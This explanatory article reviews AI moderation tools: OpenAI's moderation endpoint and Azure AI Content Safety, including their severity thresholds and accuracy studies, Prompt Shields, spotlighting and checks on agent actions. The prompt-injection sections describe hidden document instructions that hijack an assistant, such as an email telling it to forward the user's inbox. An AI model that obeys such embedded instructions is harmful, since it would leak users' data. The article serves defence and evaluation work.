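An early version of the 2022 classifier scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. It made a similar mistake with "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. To reduce such errors, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled the gap with demographic terms to make hateful examples and with objects such as "black blanket" to make harmless ones. They wanted the classifier to learn that neither a negative word nor a group's name is hateful on its own. With 69,000 curated synthetic examples in the training data, the AUPRC for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

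OpenAI still cites this result in the fairness section of its 2026 document, but it is weak evidence of fairness. Because AUPRC summarizes performance on all the text together, it can rise even if most of the remaining false alarms fall on harmless sentences about gay people. To show that the errors had become more equal, OpenAI would have to compare false positive rates between groups, as Dixon and colleagues did at Jigsaw, but the document does not include this comparison.

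The figures also come from an experimental classifier that had seen no labeled production text. When the researchers combined the same synthetic examples with domain adversarial training, the AUPRC for hate fell from 0.491 to 0.476, so the benefit depended on the training method. Every sentence the template produces about a real group is hateful, so the template alone cannot teach a classifier that "I am a gay man" is harmless.

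Markov and colleagues reported that some bias remained, so the word "gay" could raise the hate score and the word "her" could raise the sexual score. The 2025 audit found that terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in the endpoint's older model, but it did not test omni-moderation. Developers can run a basic check for such bias by sending harmless sentences that differ only in the group they name and comparing the scores.

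### Choosing a version

OpenAI's users can choose which model version they query, which Perspective's users could not. A request can name "omni-moderation-latest", which OpenAI may point to a new model at any time, or "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", a dated version. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page describes dated versions as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. It lists only one dated version, so both names probably refer to the same model for now.

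The complaint that the model can change without notice therefore applies mainly to developers who use the "latest" name, which may be a large group because OpenAI's own code examples use it. The war-film response also gives the model's name only as "omni-moderation-latest", so developers could not tell from a log of such responses when OpenAI had switched models. Anyone who has tuned a threshold or plans to publish results has good reason to request the dated version and record its name.

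However, a developer who stays on the dated version gets no improvements until they switch and retest their thresholds. OpenAI said in 2024 that scores would be much more consistent across future moderation models, which would make switching easier, but nobody can check this because omni-moderation has no successor. The dated version also runs only on OpenAI's servers, so developers can use it only as long as OpenAI keeps it available.

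## Azure AI Content Safety and Prompt Shields

Microsoft released Azure AI Content Safety in October 2023 (Visual Studio Magazine, *'Azure AI Content Safety' Service Targets Developer Online Environments*, 2023) and now calls it Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane (Microsoft, *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety*, 2025). Any application can send text or images to a standalone API and decide what to do with the result. Developers who run a model through Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI models and agents, get the same classifiers as filters around the model. Foundry checks each prompt and answer, and if either reaches the threshold, it blocks the request and returns an error naming the category.

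The service replaces Azure Content Moderator, which Microsoft will retire on 15 March 2027. Content Moderator gave a yes or no for types of content such as profanity, and its AI classifiers worked only in English. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, Content Safety instead grades harm, works in many languages, and has no built-in list of banned terms, though customers can add their own terms and train custom categories. The error rates in Hartmann and colleagues' audit are for Content Moderator, the older product.

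### What the severity levels measure

Content Safety has four harm categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Hate includes harassment and bullying, and violence includes weapons and terrorism. The service has no general category for non-violent crime, which OpenAI covers under "illicit".

The text classifier grades each category from 0 to 7. Developers can also ask for a shorter scale that merges neighbouring levels into 0, 2, 4 and 6, which correspond to safe, low, medium and high. The image classifier uses only the shorter scale. The table paraphrases Microsoft's examples for self-harm.

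| Full scale | Shorter scale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (safe) | "Killing yourself" over a work project, as a figure of speech |
| 1 | 0 (safe) | A remark that binging and purging can be a warning sign |
| 2 | 2 (low) | Oedipus stabbing his eyes |
| 3 | 2 (low) | A grieving person with thoughts of self-harm asking for advice |
| 4 | 4 (medium) | Mockery of suicides in a particular group |
| 5 | 4 (medium) | An insult telling someone to kill themselves |
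| 6 | 6 (high) | Instructions for suicide |
| 7 | 6 (high) | Praise of suicide |

Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the content to someone. The service returns no separate confidence score, so a developer can't tell whether a "medium" rating was nearly certain or only slightly more probable than "low". Severity also doesn't measure how urgently the writer needs help. The grieving person's text gets the same grade as the one about Oedipus on the shorter scale, because neither would do much harm to a reader.

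Some content graded low severity is not harmful. Microsoft's definition of low-severity hate includes positive descriptions of identity groups, and its image examples include a picture representing the "No Hate Speech" movement. An application that blocks everything graded low or higher could therefore block material from anti-hate campaigns.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a pupil sends the grieving person's message to a school's homework chatbot. If the self-harm threshold is "low", Foundry blocks the message, and the pupil who asked for help gets an error unless the developer has planned for this. If the threshold is "medium", the message reaches the language model, which can respond with support.

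Even at the "medium" threshold, a pupil who writes about wanting to die might still get an error, because Microsoft's definition of medium severity includes wishes and personal experiences of self-harm or suicide. Raising the threshold to "high" would let that message through, but it would also let through the insult at level 5. A better design is to show a helpline and alert a member of staff when a pupil's message is flagged for self-harm, and to block only the chatbot's own answers.

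The names of the settings are easy to misread. A threshold of "low" blocks low, medium and high severity, so it blocks the most. Microsoft's *Enum "AOAI Policy Harms Severity"*, a reference page for the settings, correctly describes "low" as the strictest, but a table in Microsoft's documentation wrongly describes it as the least restrictive and "high" as the most restrictive. Microsoft also suggests "High blocking" as a possible reason for Foundry blocking legitimate content, so a developer misled by the table could move from "high" to "low" and block more of it.

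### Defaults and languages

Foundry's default threshold for text is "medium" in all four categories, for both prompts and answers. For image generation, Microsoft gives the default as "medium" in its newer documentation but "low" for the older "classic" version of the Foundry portal, so developers should check the setting on their own deployment. In the classic version, the filters for two of Meta's Llama vision models check only text, so they don't catch harmful images.

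The default may also be too strict for some uses. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse it, but its definition of "safe" covers violent terms used in history and education. A history-teaching site would have to test how the classifier rates such references.

Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the service supports more than 100 languages, but warns that quality may vary outside those eight.

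### How accurate the content classifiers are

In its announcement, *Public Preview*, Microsoft promised fewer false positives than most existing tools. But its documentation, including the Transparency Note, gives no error rates. Independent researchers have mostly published F1 scores, given here as percentages. These scores combine precision and recall, so they do not show how often the service flags harmless text.

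*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared Content Safety with other services and with open models. Azure's F1 averaged 48.1 over six public collections of prompts, ahead of OpenAI's endpoint (36.7) and Perspective (32.3) but far behind WildGuard, an open model that scored 84.2. Azure's scores ranged from 80.6 on OpenAI's public test set to 5.3 on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help.

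The differences in taxonomy probably explain part of that range. Choi and colleagues also wrote a test with prompts from finance, medicine and law. One is a request for ways to hide high "haircuts", the reductions that firms apply to an asset's value to allow for risk. An answer could help someone commit fraud, but the request contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm. Azure scored 14.1 on these prompts, and OpenAI and Perspective scored below 1. The researchers designed the test to expose this weakness and to show the strengths of their own model, which scored 93.3. Even so, a bank that relied on Content Safety alone would have little protection against such requests.

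Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, tested Azure on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only unsafe prompts. A classifier can't raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is 100% and F1 depends only on recall:

F1 = (2 × recall) / (1 + recall).

Azure's F1 of 59.3 therefore corresponds to a recall of about 42%, and OpenAI's 81.0 to about 68%. On SORRY-Bench, another set of unsafe prompts, each service caught about 29%. Tan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. This suits scores better than severity levels, so another threshold might have given Azure a higher recall.

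Azure's results depend on how it is set up. On OpenAI's public test set, Azure scored 70.6 in this study and 80.6 in the one by Choi and colleagues. *Aetheria* (2025), which describes a rival moderation system, reports that flagging everything from "low" upwards worked best for Azure in its tests. This threshold is stricter than Microsoft's default and may flag too much on a site where harm is rare.

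Tan and colleagues also tested Singapore's languages. On one set of local comments, Azure scored 67.0 in Malay and 66.2 in Chinese, although only Chinese is among the eight languages it was trained on. In Tamil, also outside the eight, its scores ranged from 30.1 to 75.3 across three test sets. The list of trained languages therefore does not reliably predict how well the service will work on a particular site.

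### Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields began in November 2023 as Jailbreak Risk Detection, which covered only user prompt attacks. In March 2024 Microsoft renamed it and added detection of document attacks (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*).

Document attacks are harder to recognise because the same words can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Zarfati gives the example of an instruction to find recent important emails and forward them to an outside address. This may be an ordinary request when the user types it, but if it appears in an email that the assistant is summarising, someone else is trying to take control. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, point out that even without an attacker, a model may act on instructions in a document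 that the writer meant for a human reader.

Foundry checks what the user sends for both user prompt attacks and document attacks. It also checks for document attacks in what an agent's tools return, such as the text of a web page. (An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools.) Each result contains two true-or-false values, "detected" and "filtered". If "detected" is true and "filtered" is false, Prompt Shields found an attack but let the request continue.

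That happens when the developer has chosen to annotate rather than block. Annotating lets the developer count false alarms during a trial, before they affect anyone. For agents, though, Foundry only offers annotation combined with blocking. There is also no score to adjust, so a developer who gets too many false alarms can't raise a threshold. Microsoft suggests switching to annotation or exempting trusted sources from document scanning.

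Foundry's default settings check for user prompt attacks but not for document attacks. The developer of an email assistant, which needs the document check most, has to switch it on.

Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates for Prompt Shields either. For *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Microsoft's public contest to test defences for an email assistant, the organisers tuned Prompt Shields and the other classifiers to keep false positives below 5% on their calibration data. Customers may see a different rate, but even 5% would be high for a busy assistant. If one email in 10,000 contained an attack, a 5% false positive rate would produce about 500 false alarms per attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for agents, therefore measures how many attacks a detector catches when its false positive rate is 1%. At that rate, the email assistant's detector would still raise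 about 100 false alarms per attack.

### Spotlighting

Prompt Shields also includes spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the model's input. It aims to stop the model from obeying hidden instructions even when the detector misses them. The model otherwise receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell where each part came from.

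The application first separates the untrusted document from the rest of the prompt and marks it. In the developer's instructions, it then describes the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in marked text. Hines and colleagues tested three kinds of marking. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, as in "In^this^manner^Cosette". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which uses letters, digits and a few symbols and which a capable model can still read.

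The experiment used 1,000 generated documents that each contained an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Three OpenAI models summarised the documents or answered questions about them. Without a defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the hidden instruction in more than half of the summaries. Telling it to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. On questions about the documents, 8% of attacks still succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

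The researchers also tested whether marking hurt the models' performance on tasks. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo perform much worse because the model made decoding mistakes, but it had little effect on GPT-4. The researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

These results can't predict how current models would fare against varied attacks, because the newest models tested date from June 2023 and every document contained a variation of the same simple attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that spotlighting made attacks on Google's Gemini less likely to succeed while mostly preserving the quality of summaries, though it had limits there too.

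Foundry's version uses base64 and is off by default. Microsoft does not charge for it directly, but encoding makes documents longer. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes of text. The number of tokens, the pieces of text by which models are usually priced, can grow by more than a third because encoded text doesn't split into familiar words. A long document may then exceed the model's input limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its reply, which would confuse a user who had only asked for a summary.

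Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether spotlighting works for agents. Microsoft says Foundry's guided set-up turns on spotlighting for agents that use tools. But in its overview of guardrails, it lists spotlighting as unsupported for agents and warns that unsupported controls have no effect on them. Developers should therefore test spotlighting with their agents before relying on it.

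### Checking what an agent does

An agent that can send emails or make payments can do damage without writing anything offensive. Microsoft therefore developed task adherence, which compares the agent's planned action with the user's request. *Keeping Agents on Track* (katelynrothney, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, explains how it works. Before the agent uses a tool, the application sends the conversation, a list of available tools and the planned tool call to the API. The API returns true or false, with a reason if it finds a mismatch. The application can then log the problem, block the call or ask a person to approve it.

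Task adherence could detect that an agent is preparing to forward a user's whole inbox when the user asked for a summary of an email, even if Prompt Shields missed the instruction that caused the action. It is less likely to help when a harmful action resembles the one the user requested. The announcement includes no accuracy figures, and Microsoft still lists the feature as a preview.

Foundry can also run its content filters on what an agent sends to a tool and on what the tool returns. Both checks are in preview, and developers must add them explicitly. An agent's own settings completely replace those of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, a developer sets a violence threshold for an agent's inputs and outputs but none for its tools, so Foundry does not check the tool traffic for violence.

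In 2026 Microsoft extended content checks to tool traffic in Azure API Management, a gateway that companies place between their applications and the services they use. According to InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety*, the gateway can now check messages between agents, as well as requests and responses that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The same policy can check for prompt attacks. When it finds a violation in a streamed answer, it stops forwarding the text but returns no error. Agents must therefore be able to handle incomplete answers, or they may treat them as complete.

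### Limiting the damage

Determined attackers can evade detectors such as Prompt Shields. Microsoft calls Prompt Shields and spotlighting probabilistic defences, meaning they make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. It also tries to design its products so that an attack that gets through does little harm, and says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections".

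Restricting what the model can reach limits the damage a hidden instruction can do. An attacker who takes control of an assistant can use whatever access the assistant has, which is often the same as the user's. Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them. This protection works even if a hidden instruction fools both the detector and the model, but it also denies summaries to employees who have a good reason to ask for them. Microsoft also blocks some known ways an assistant could leak data, including certain untrusted links in its replies.

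Microsoft requires the user's consent for actions that remain risky. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that such steps make a product less convenient. The safeguard also depends on the user reading the draft, which becomes less likely the more often the assistant asks for approval.
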